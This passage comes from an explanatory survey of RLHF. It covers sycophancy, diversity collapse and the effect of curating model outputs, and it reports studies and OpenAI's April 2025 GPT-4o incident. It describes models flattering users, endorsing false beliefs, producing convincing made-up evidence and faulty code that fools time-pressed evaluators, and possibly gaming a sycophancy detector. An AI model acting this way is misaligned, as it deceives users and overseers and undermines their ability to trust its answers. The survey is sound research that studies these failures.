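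The penalty stops sycophancy from growing but does not remove any that the starting model already had. It also requires a program that detects whether a user's belief is false and whether an answer endorses it. Training against such a program may teach the model to exploit the program's mistakes, for example by endorsing a false belief through selective framing. The researchers did not test the penalty in training, although they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

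They tested this diagnosis by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt containing a user's mistake, then scoring them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. This could explain the mixed results in the earlier Claude experiments, because the same reward model can reduce sycophancy on most questions and increase it on a large minority.

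### Answers that persuade without being right

Raters can also choose a wrong answer because they cannot see the error. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training makes such errors harder to spot. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write tests and run it. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and they earned more for correct decisions.

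The table shows how often the evaluators were wrong, and how often they accepted a wrong answer as correct.

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' errors before RLHF | Errors after | Wrong answers accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
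| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's answers after its training, but the share of correct answers barely changed. In one case, the evaluators' error rate exceeded the 50% expected from guessing between two options. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

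The trained models produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more convincing made-up evidence. Their programs were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the benchmark's own tests.

Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for the experiment. The reward models never received the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but not check it against the text. The language model received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage, which was too little to determine the answer in about 87% of cases. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

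Chandna and colleagues reran the version of the experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes. They used a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave the full passages to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the newer model with shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges in earlier work had not read the whole passage either, but Chandna and colleagues say those judges had other help.

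The critics did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two versions. The original result still shows that people under time pressure can approve more wrong answers after training, but it is a poor estimate of how often ordinary RLHF causes this, because a reward model without access to the facts can reward little except persuasiveness. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in a commercial product trained on user feedback.

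### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail.

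OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effects.

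The problem got through several kinds of testing. Automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results from users and released the model. The trial was a weak check on the new reward because both relied partly on users' immediate approval, so a model that learns to please users should do well in it.

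OpenAI began the release on 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will test for sycophancy before release and may block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

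Human feedback contributed to the fault but also helped correct it. Expert testers sensed a problem before release, and OpenAI acted after monitoring how people used the model and what they said about it. Human judgement could still correct the model, but only because OpenAI looked beyond the ratings used in training.

### Are current models less sycophantic?

Models have become much better at resisting simple pressure. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested three recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on questions like those of Sharma and colleagues, with two prompting methods. In 22 of 24 combinations, none of the answers were sycophantic.

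Harder tests give less favourable results. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) had a model play a user who repeats requests, pushes back and cites personal experience over five messages. Eight widely used models gave way or flattered the user in 26% to 64% of the scenarios, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 27%. Of the failures that the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a single-question test would miss most of them. The researchers selected scenarios likely to cause failures, so these rates do not describe everyday conversations.

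Trends over time are also weak. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave more reasons for the user's position than against it, with no significant trend by release date since 2024. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score for Google's Gemini rose from 1.43 in version 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic reports a small improvement on its own audit, from 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.60 for Opus 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, but gives no margin of error.

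Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways of measuring it and note that researchers had not tested whether people perceive the measured answers as sycophantic. Researchers can also mistake sympathy for agreement. Pulipaka and colleagues scored the two separately, and found that an instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate from 27% to 3% but raised the share of cold or dismissive conversations from 1% to 16%. An instruction that asked for both accuracy and warmth cut the sycophancy rate to 8% without making the model colder. The researchers had tuned that instruction to their own test, so it may work less well elsewhere, but the models can evidently resist pressure much better than they do by default.

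### Does better-informed judgement help?

One reply to this evidence is that the errors come from how developers collect feedback. A quick rating mostly records a first impression, and users who ask for advice about themselves have a stake in the answer.

People like being told they are right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. Training on such ratings would reward advice that makes users less willing to repair their relationships.

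It is less clear whether a personal stake causes this preference. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback favours sycophancy more when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people favour answers that repeat their own misconceptions. In Anthropic's early comparisons, where Sharma and colleagues found a preference for agreement, raters judged replies to their own messages. But none of this work directly compares ratings from prompt writers with ratings from other people. In a second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 804 people read about someone else's conflict, imagined themselves in that person's place, and also rated sycophantic answers 9% higher.

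The evidence for giving raters more time and information is stronger. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers, which came from people who had worked without a time limit. These models gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, accuracy also improved greatly once the reward model and the language model had the full passage, even though the reward model still learned from ordinary human preferences.

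Raters can also wait to judge a model's advice until they see what happens when someone follows it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products when the customer could not. In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three had it. A model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, which would please the customer only until the television arrived.

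The researchers scored the benefit to the customer as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the average benefit fell below zero, so customers would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. They then simulated the purchase and its outcome before asking for a rating. With this change, both satisfaction and benefit rose, and the average benefit became positive. The method works because an answer can change what a customer expects from a television, but it can't change the television's actual resolution.

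Another language model played the customers and raters during training, so this is evidence about the timing of feedback more than about human raters. In a separate study, real people made better choices with the assistant trained on outcomes and were more satisfied with it. That assistant also did better on TruthfulQA, although it was trained only on shopping.

Developers can also improve the reward model without collecting new judgements. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before Claude 2's reward model scored it. Selecting answers with these scores produced less sycophancy than selecting with the ordinary scores. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model chose a sycophantic answer from 4,096 candidates about 75% of the time, while a perfect judge of truth would have done so about 25% of the time. Sharma and colleagues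 also suggest pooling more people's choices, but this would not remove misconceptions that most raters share.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when users later find out whether the advice was good, as they do with advice about which television to buy. But someone who follows bad advice about a quarrel may never hear the other person's side, and could still be satisfied with the advice months later.

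## Does human feedback keep a model's writing close to human writing?

A model's writing can be close to human writing in two ways. Each answer can resemble something a person would write, and a set of answers can vary as much as answers from different people do. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the first without the second. A model asked five times for a joke about coffee says every time that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. A person could easily have written that joke, but five people probably wouldn't all choose it.

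Researchers call this narrowing of a model's answers diversity collapse or mode collapse. It happens even though RLHF often includes two features that keep a model's output close to human text.

### What holds the model in place

The KL penalty ties the model to a starting model that learned mostly from human writing, and it keeps every answer possible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that if the starting model gives every answer some probability, the best model under the penalty does too. But the proof sets no minimum, so a probability of one in a million satisfies it.

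The penalty is an average over the answers that the trained model gives, so it rises only slightly when the model drops some of its answers. If the starting model spreads its answers evenly over 1,000 jokes and training leaves only one of them, the penalty is β · ln 1,000, or 0.69 points at β = 0.1. With only two equally likely answers, dropping one adds 0.07 points. If the model instead settles on a joke that it used to tell once in a million attempts, the penalty is 1.38 points. The penalty is therefore better at preventing strange text than at preserving variety.

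The second feature is the pretraining mix that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT. They added a term to the training objective:

γ · E[log π(z)]

Here z is a passage of pretraining text and γ is the weight of the term. The term averages over existing text, so it penalizes the model for giving a low probability to something people wrote. Adding it restored most of the test results that RLHF had lowered. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a larger KL penalty instead, but that reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading comprehension scores.

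However, the mix rewards the model for continuing documents, not for answering requests. A model could predict a wide range of web text and still give nearly the same reply each time someone asks for a joke.

### How a mild preference becomes near-certainty

Suppose that the starting model gives two answers equally often and that 60% of raters prefer answer A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. By the reweighting formula, the odds in favour of A after training are

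(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

At β = 1, the model gives A 60% of the time, which matches the raters. At β = 0.1, the odds of A are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98% of the time. The KL penalty does not prevent this because moving from 50% to 98% raises the average reward by 0.20 points and the penalty by only 0.06.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell derive this rule for RLHF and DPO in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025). They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to between the 10th and 100th power. In one of their examples, people split 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% over four ways to reduce income inequality. If the rewards reflect those shares and all four answers start out equally likely, a model trained at β = 0.1 will pick the most popular one more than 99.99% of the time.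 The rule applies equally to style, so if raters slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the model will almost stop using the other.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, similarly conclude that the objective itself specifies a narrow set of answers, so a better training algorithm would only bring the model closer to that set. They add that if the starting model gave one good answer 100 times less often than another with the same reward, changing β, the weight on the KL penalty, cannot narrow the gap, because training preserves that ratio.

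Researchers disagree about which part of the objective to blame for the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the reward term. A model gives common answers more often during training, so those answers receive larger updates and become even more common, and the penalty only counteracts this. In the reweighting formula, a larger β preserves more variety, which supports Sinha and colleagues on the direction of the penalty's effect. But Slocum and colleagues fairly object that the penalty controls two things with one number. A developer who raises β to keep variety also keeps more of the starting model's faults.

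Amplifying the majority's choice is often useful. If 60% of raters chose answer A and the other 40% chose answer B by mistake, the developer wants a model that almost always gives answer A. Slocum and colleagues accept this, and note that much of the disagreement in Anthropic's comparisons is probably error. But the formula amplifies the majority's choice just as strongly when a 60–40 split reflects a difference in taste.

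### Do raters prefer ordinary writing?

Amplification narrows a model towards whatever raters favour. Zhang and colleagues propose that raters favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They cite psychological findings that people like things more when they have encountered them before, and are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easy to read.

*Verbalized Sampling* tested whether raters prefer typical text, using HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper reports results for 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings. The researchers measured how typical an answer was by the average log-probability that a large base model gave its tokens. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. When an answer's advantage in typicality over the other answer rose from one standard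 deviation below average to one above, its chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

Typicality may not be the whole cause. The researchers matched the answers for correctness but not for clarity, and a clearly written answer may be both more predictable and more helpful.

If raters do reward typicality for its own sake, training sharpens the starting model's habits. Suppose that the reward is an answer's true quality, q(y), plus α times the logarithm of its starting probability. The reweighting formula then gives probabilities proportional to

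π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(q(y)/β)

The estimate of α from one base model was 0.57, which gives an exponent of 6.7 when β is 0.1. If two one-token answers are equally good but one starts out twice as likely as the other, it ends up about 100 times as likely.

For longer answers, the effect is much weaker than this formula implies. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of n tokens, the exponent should be 1 + α/(nβ), so at 100 tokens the exponent is only 1.06. Typicality bias of the measured size could therefore explain why a model keeps naming the same US state, but it is a weaker explanation for why its stories resemble each other.

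The bias also appears when a model does the rating. Zhang and colleagues checked how often five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. They did so 52% to 56% of the time when people had compared summaries of Reddit posts, and about 58% to 60% of the time on a dataset that GPT-4 had labelled. The pairs were not matched for quality, but these results give no reason to think that replacing people with a model would remove the bias.

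### Overused words

Chat models use some words, such as "delve" and "intricate", far more than people do. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether raters' preferences explain this. They took 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020, before chat models were widely available, and had two versions of Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, continue each abstract from its first half. One version was the base model and the other had gone through post-training, including DPO.

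| Word | Uses per million words, base model | Uses per million words, after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |

Post-training moved the model's vocabulary away from human writing. The post-trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those words more often than the scientists had in the real second halves of the abstracts.

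To see whether raters could have caused this, Juzek and Ward had the post-trained model write many versions of 50 abstracts. They selected 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version containing many of the favoured words and one containing few. They then recruited 400 people to choose between the paired versions. Most were in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries where English is widely used. After the researchers removed careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices were for the version with more of the favoured words.

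This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The main significance test treats every choice as independent, although each participant made as many as 20 choices. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, but with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the true figure could easily be 50%.

A preference that small could still matter, because the formula turns 52.4% into 72% at β = 0.1 and into more than 99.9% at β = 0.01. But it does not explain the rise of "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most, because participants chose the version containing it only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that participants may have learned to recognise the word as a sign of machine writing. Overused words could also come from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, although Juzek and Ward consider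 feedback more likely.

### Which stage of training removes variety?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), which studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters. Olmo 3 is a family of models whose developers publish both the training data and the model at each stage. Each version answered every prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks that included summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and contested questions. Another program then measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

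Two branches of the family went through the same three stages with different data. The Think branch, which reasons before answering, first learned to imitate about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The examples for the Instruct branch, which answers directly, came from a wider range of sources. The table shows how much each stage changed the variety of answers, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

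| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

In both branches, the largest loss of variety came from imitating example answers, before any training on preferences. DPO removed much more variety from the Instruct branch than from the Think branch, probably because the Think branch had little left to lose. Instruct's supervised training began from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its variety, and the broader examples brought some of it back. The final models were almost equally narrow, although they had lost their variety at different stages.

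People did not label the preference pairs in this experiment. Some pairs set a stronger model's answer against a weaker model's, and GPT models judged others. Diversity collapse can therefore happen without human feedback. It can also happen without any preference data, since Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write that training on verifiable rewards often lowers success over many attempts.

Training on human preferences can also make a model's answers less varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, describe a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues in which RLHF reduced the variety of summaries, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety for general instructions, so the size of the effect depends on the task.

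The stories in the Olmo experiment show that quality can rise as variety falls. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But 16 stories from the final models were only as varied as about 2.6 completely different ones, compared with about 6.9 for the base model. The judge compared two stories at a time, so it could not penalise a model for writing much the same story again and again. Raters who compare two answers to one prompt have the same limitation.

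As the Think model's stories became more alike in meaning during post-training, their score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A developer who counted only distinct words and phrases would have concluded that post-training had made the stories more diverse.

A third branch skipped the first two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but it answered only 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Its stories were no better than the base model's.

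These results come from one family of fairly small models and use the base model as the baseline. A base model's answers may vary partly because many of them are poor, so their variety is an imperfect stand-in for the variety of human writing.

### Is the missing variety just wrong answers?

Developers want some narrowing. If a base model gives ten different answers to a sum, at least nine are wrong, and training should remove them. Karouzos and colleagues tested how much of the loss of diversity this explains by repeating their measurements on only the correct answers, for six tasks that a program can mark.

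| Task | Share of the narrowing that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following explicit instructions about format | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57% to 64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Removing errors explains nearly all of the loss of variety on one programming test, but very little of it on instructions about format. On school mathematics, the base model got about 8.5 of its 16 answers right, and the final models got about 15 right. The final models' correct answers were slightly less varied than the base model's.

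This defence is hardest to apply to questions on which people reasonably disagree, because no program can mark the answers. The Think model lost 78% of its variety on a set of prompts about contested topics, one of the largest losses. Karouzos and colleagues point out that they measured how much the answers varied, not which opinions disappeared. A model could vary its wording widely and still leave out a minority view.

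Narrowing can also make errors more consistent. On TruthfulQA, taking the most frequent of 16 answers gave worse results than taking a single answer, because the models kept repeating some of the misconceptions that its questions elicit.

### Can users ask for what is missing?

A narrow default would matter less if users could easily get something else by asking. In experiments by Dierking and colleagues, however, one-sided training made models worse at taking the opposite side on request. The loss extended to questions about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of training. With RLHF and DPO, the loss was larger when the KL penalty was weaker. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option from a list could still argue for it in their own words, but further training weakened that ability too. Developers therefore need to test how well a model takes the opposite side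 on request, as well as its default answers.

For jokes and stories, asking a model for several answers at once works fairly well. Zhang and colleagues ask for five answers along with the probability of each, a method they call verbalized sampling. In a small study, people rated how different the two outputs in a pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
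|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list accounts for almost all of the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as an ordinary request for many answers, and sometimes worse. Asking for probabilities may help more with poems and stories.

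Zhang and colleagues estimate that their method recovers about two thirds of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers cannot fix diversity collapse only by changing how they use the finished model. They tested this by switching off the Think model's reasoning, which did not bring variety back, but they did not ask for several answers at once, so the two results are compatible. Much of the variety is still in the model, and some requests bring out more of it than others.

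### Training for variety

Developers can also change the training. Slocum and colleagues divide the KL penalty into two parts with separate weights. One part, with weight α, rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers. The other, with weight β, charges it for text that the starting model would rarely write. In the example with two equally likely answers, the odds in favour of the one that 60% of raters prefer become

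(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/α)

When α is 0.1, this is ordinary RLHF and the answer's share is 98%. The share falls to 88% when α is 0.2 and to 60% when α is 1, the same as its share among the raters.

The researchers tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model, using Anthropic's comparisons. When asked for very short stories about a doctor and a relative, the version trained with ordinary DPO kept using the same doctor's name and family relationship. Choosing each token more randomly increased variety but also produced strings of nonsense. The new method gave similar variety with far fewer such errors, although quality fell when the researchers set α too high.

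*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the training objective but changes which answers are compared. For each prompt, the model writes a pool of answers and a reward model scores them. The model is then trained to prefer the most unusual of the high-scoring answers to the most ordinary of the low-scoring ones. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B named more than 10% of its invented people Astrid. The method produced up to 46% more variety than standard methods in the invented people's names, cities and jobs, and 75% more in story ideas, at similar quality.

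GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good answers that the starting model rarely gives. If one good answer is ten times rarer than another, adding β · ln 10 to its reward, or 0.23 points at β = 0.1, makes the two equally likely after training. They report more variety with no loss of quality, whether or not a program can check the answers.

Most of these methods treat all good answers alike, which suits jokes better than political opinions. Dierking and colleagues let the developer specify how often each perspective should appear, and add a penalty for departing from that mix. They show theoretically that the penalty changes how often each perspective appears but does not change how RLHF distributes answers within each one. In two small tests, the method moved a model closer to the chosen mix on one cultural question while the model learned to favour one side of a different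 question. Somebody still has to choose the mix, and raters' comparisons do not determine what it should be.

### Learning variety from human answers

Skobelev and colleagues measured the chance that two of a model's answers to the same question match, then divided it by the same chance for people. If people divide evenly among four options, two of them will agree 25% of the time. If a model divides its answers evenly between two options, two of its answers will match 50% of the time, so the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers vary as much as people's do.

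The researchers tested four models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters on questions from three large social surveys. Three of the models were too uniform at first, with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. After enough supervised fine-tuning on real people's responses, all four had ratios close to 1. A similar test measured how alike the models' solutions to programming problems were, and the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64. Models with ratios below 1 were more varied than human programmers. Fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions.

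A short proof shows why this works. Supervised fine-tuning reduces the KL divergence from the human answers to the model, which is averaged over what people wrote. If that divergence is D, the model's chance of repeating itself differs from the human chance by at most √D. With D at 0.01, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. The KL penalty in RLHF is averaged over the model's own answers instead, so answers can disappear with little increase in the penalty.

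The models were small, and survey responses are much simpler than essays or stories. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning also does not guarantee human-like variety, because it moves a model's variety towards that of whoever wrote the examples. In these experiments people wrote them, but the Think branch of Olmo 3 lost most of its variety by imitating two other models. Skobelev and colleagues add that more data would not fix the narrowing caused by preference training itself. A developer who wants a model to vary as people do therefore needs people's own answers or an objective designed to keep variety, not just more comparisons.

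## Can human selection stop models from degrading when they train on model output?

Model output enters training data when developers add it deliberately and when they collect web pages that contain it. People can influence the process at two points. A developer may pretrain a model on a mixture of human and machine writing and then collect human feedback on the resulting model. Or people may choose which outputs enter the next model's training data, as a user does by generating four images and publishing one.

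Feedback on a finished model can do little to restore what machine-written pages leave out. If such pages have made some kind of sentence ten times rarer than it is in human writing, RLHF can restore it only if raters reward that kind specifically. Raters who compare two answers can discourage nonsense or repetition, but they can't see what is missing from thousands of other answers. Keeping machine-written pages out of pretraining is also difficult, because reliably detecting generated text is still an open problem, as *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) notes.

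The mathematical results on selection apply when somebody chooses the training data, and most also assume a well-organised process. According to *SynthSentry*, the published remedies for collapse require a developer who controls the training loop, knows which model wrote the text or has correct labels. Someone who collects pages from the web may meet none of these conditions.

### Choosing is easier than producing

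Selection can only help if the model sometimes produces something better than its usual output. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, measured how often this happens on a task with checkable answers. They used 200,000 examples to train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 matrix. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. The trained model then produced up to 50 candidate answers for each new matrix. In the table, an answer counts as right if it is within 1% of the correct one.

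| Candidates per matrix | At least one candidate is right | The model's own first choice is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 34.9% | 19.7% |
| 10 | 43.1% | 19.5% |
| 25 | 53.2% | 19.3% |
| 50 | 60.4% | 19.2% |

With 50 candidates, the best one was right 60.4% of the time, but the one to which the model assigned the highest probability was right only 19.2% of the time. At a stricter tolerance of 0.5%, the figures were 22.9% and 2.4%. The model therefore often generated a right answer but did not rank it first. A selector who can recognise right answers adds information that the model lacks, without having to solve the problem.

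This advantage depends on the task. A computer can check eigenvalues almost instantly, and most people can tell which of two jokes is funnier, but checking a legal argument may take as long as writing one.

### How accurate must the selector be?

Feng and colleagues also worked out how many mistakes a selector can make. Suppose that every question has two possible answers and that a model has labelled a very large number of questions, getting a share p of them wrong. The selector keeps each right label with probability φ and each wrong label with probability ψ. The kept data then contain right and wrong labels in the proportion (1 − p)φ to pψ. Right labels are in the majority as long as p is below

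p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

They call p* the breakdown point. They prove that a simple classifier trained on unlimited data always gives the best possible answer if the labelling model's error rate is below p*, and learns the opposite of the truth if the error rate is above it.

A selector that keeps 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones has a breakdown point of 1/(1 + 0.3/0.9), or 0.75. Without selection, right and wrong labels are kept at the same rate (φ = ψ), and the breakdown point is 0.5. If a model labels 1,000 questions and gets 600 of them wrong, a model trained on all 1,000 labels would learn mostly errors. The selector would keep 360 of the 400 right labels and 180 of the 600 wrong ones, so right labels would outnumber wrong ones two to one. A selector that never kept a wrong label would have a breakdown point of 1 and could use labels from any model that gets at least some right.

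Real data are limited, so the change is gradual. In a simulation with a weak selector, Feng and colleagues got better results from about 10,000 selected examples than from a larger number. The proof also treats the wrong labels as random. If a model and its selector share a misconception, most labels on that subject can be wrong even when the overall error rate is far below p*.

The researchers then returned to the eigenvalues, using a program with access to the true values to select answers. It kept every right answer and let through wrong ones with a probability they varied. They trained new models from scratch on the selected examples. Without selection, even 10 million model-generated examples, 50 times the size of the original training set, produced a model worse than the one that had generated them. Perfect selection nearly doubled accuracy.

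The new models overtook the old one at a breakdown point of about 0.65, where the selector let through 54% of the wrong answers. Since the original model was wrong about 80% of the time, roughly two thirds of the kept answers must have been wrong. Under the two-answer theory, the selector would have to be stricter. One likely reason a looser one was enough is that eigenvalues can be wrong in many ways, so the errors do not all bias the new model in the same direction.

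### A stronger model can choose worse

For a more realistic test, Feng and colleagues used 307,000 news articles with professionally written summaries. They fine-tuned Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, on an eighth of the collection, and had it summarise all the articles. They compared three ways of choosing which of its summaries to train on:

- A program kept the summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones, as measured by ROUGE.
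- A fine-tuned Llama 3 model kept the summaries it found most probable.
- Llama 2 itself kept the summaries it found most probable.

Selection by ROUGE worked best. The top eighth of the machine-written summaries trained a better model than the full set of professional summaries did. But the researchers used the same metric, ROUGE, to score the new models. Stiennon and colleagues had found that ROUGE predicted people's preferences less well than a reward model trained on human comparisons.

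Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2 by the same measure, yet its choices were about as useful as random ones. Llama 2's own choices were better, and a model trained on them outperformed the original. A selector needs to separate this particular model's good outputs from its bad ones, and skill at writing summaries does not guarantee that ability. The breakdown point, adapted to graded scores, ranked the selectors correctly. A developer can estimate it on a small sample with known answers before doing any training.

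The researchers attribute Llama 2's apparent self-improvement to new articles. Llama 2 chose from summaries of all the articles, seven eighths of which it had not seen in training, so its successor learned from articles that were new to Llama 2. In the eigenvalue task, the model could only choose among its own answers to the same question, and its choices did not help.

### What repeated selection does to a model

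The work on eigenvalues and summaries covers one round of selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each new model trains on selected outputs of the last. Its example is Midjourney, which generates four images from a written prompt. Users request a larger version of the one they like, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged images. Training on JourneyDB therefore means training only on images that users picked.

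In the mathematical version, a model produces K outputs and a person picks one. If r(i) is the reward of output i, the chance of picking it is

e^r(i) / (e^r(1) + … + e^r(K))

For K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The next model trains only on the picked outputs. When K is large, the sum in the denominator is close to K times the average of e^r, so one round multiplies each output's probability by e^r and rescales the total to 100%. RLHF with β = 1 does the same. After t rounds the multiplier is e^(t·r), the same as from RLHF with β = 1/t starting from the original model.

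The equivalence is surprising because nobody trains a reward model or sets a KL penalty, and each model is only trained to imitate its data. The effective β falls with each round, so repeated selection behaves like RLHF with an ever weaker tie to the starting model. The table continues the earlier example of three answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 3.

| Rounds | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Average reward | Variance of reward |
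|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 41% | 47% | 12% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 10% | 31% | 59% | 2.07 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.04% | 1% | 99% | 2.98 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1 in 150 billion | 1 in 17 million | almost 100% | 3.00 | almost 0 |

Answer A made up most of the original output, but after ten rounds it would never appear. This would happen even if raters didn't dislike it much, as long as they preferred another answer in every round.

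Having people choose from fewer candidates slows the process, because with K candidates no output can become more than K times as common in a single round. The first round raises C from 1% to about 3.2% with four candidates, as on Midjourney, and to about 1.9% with two.

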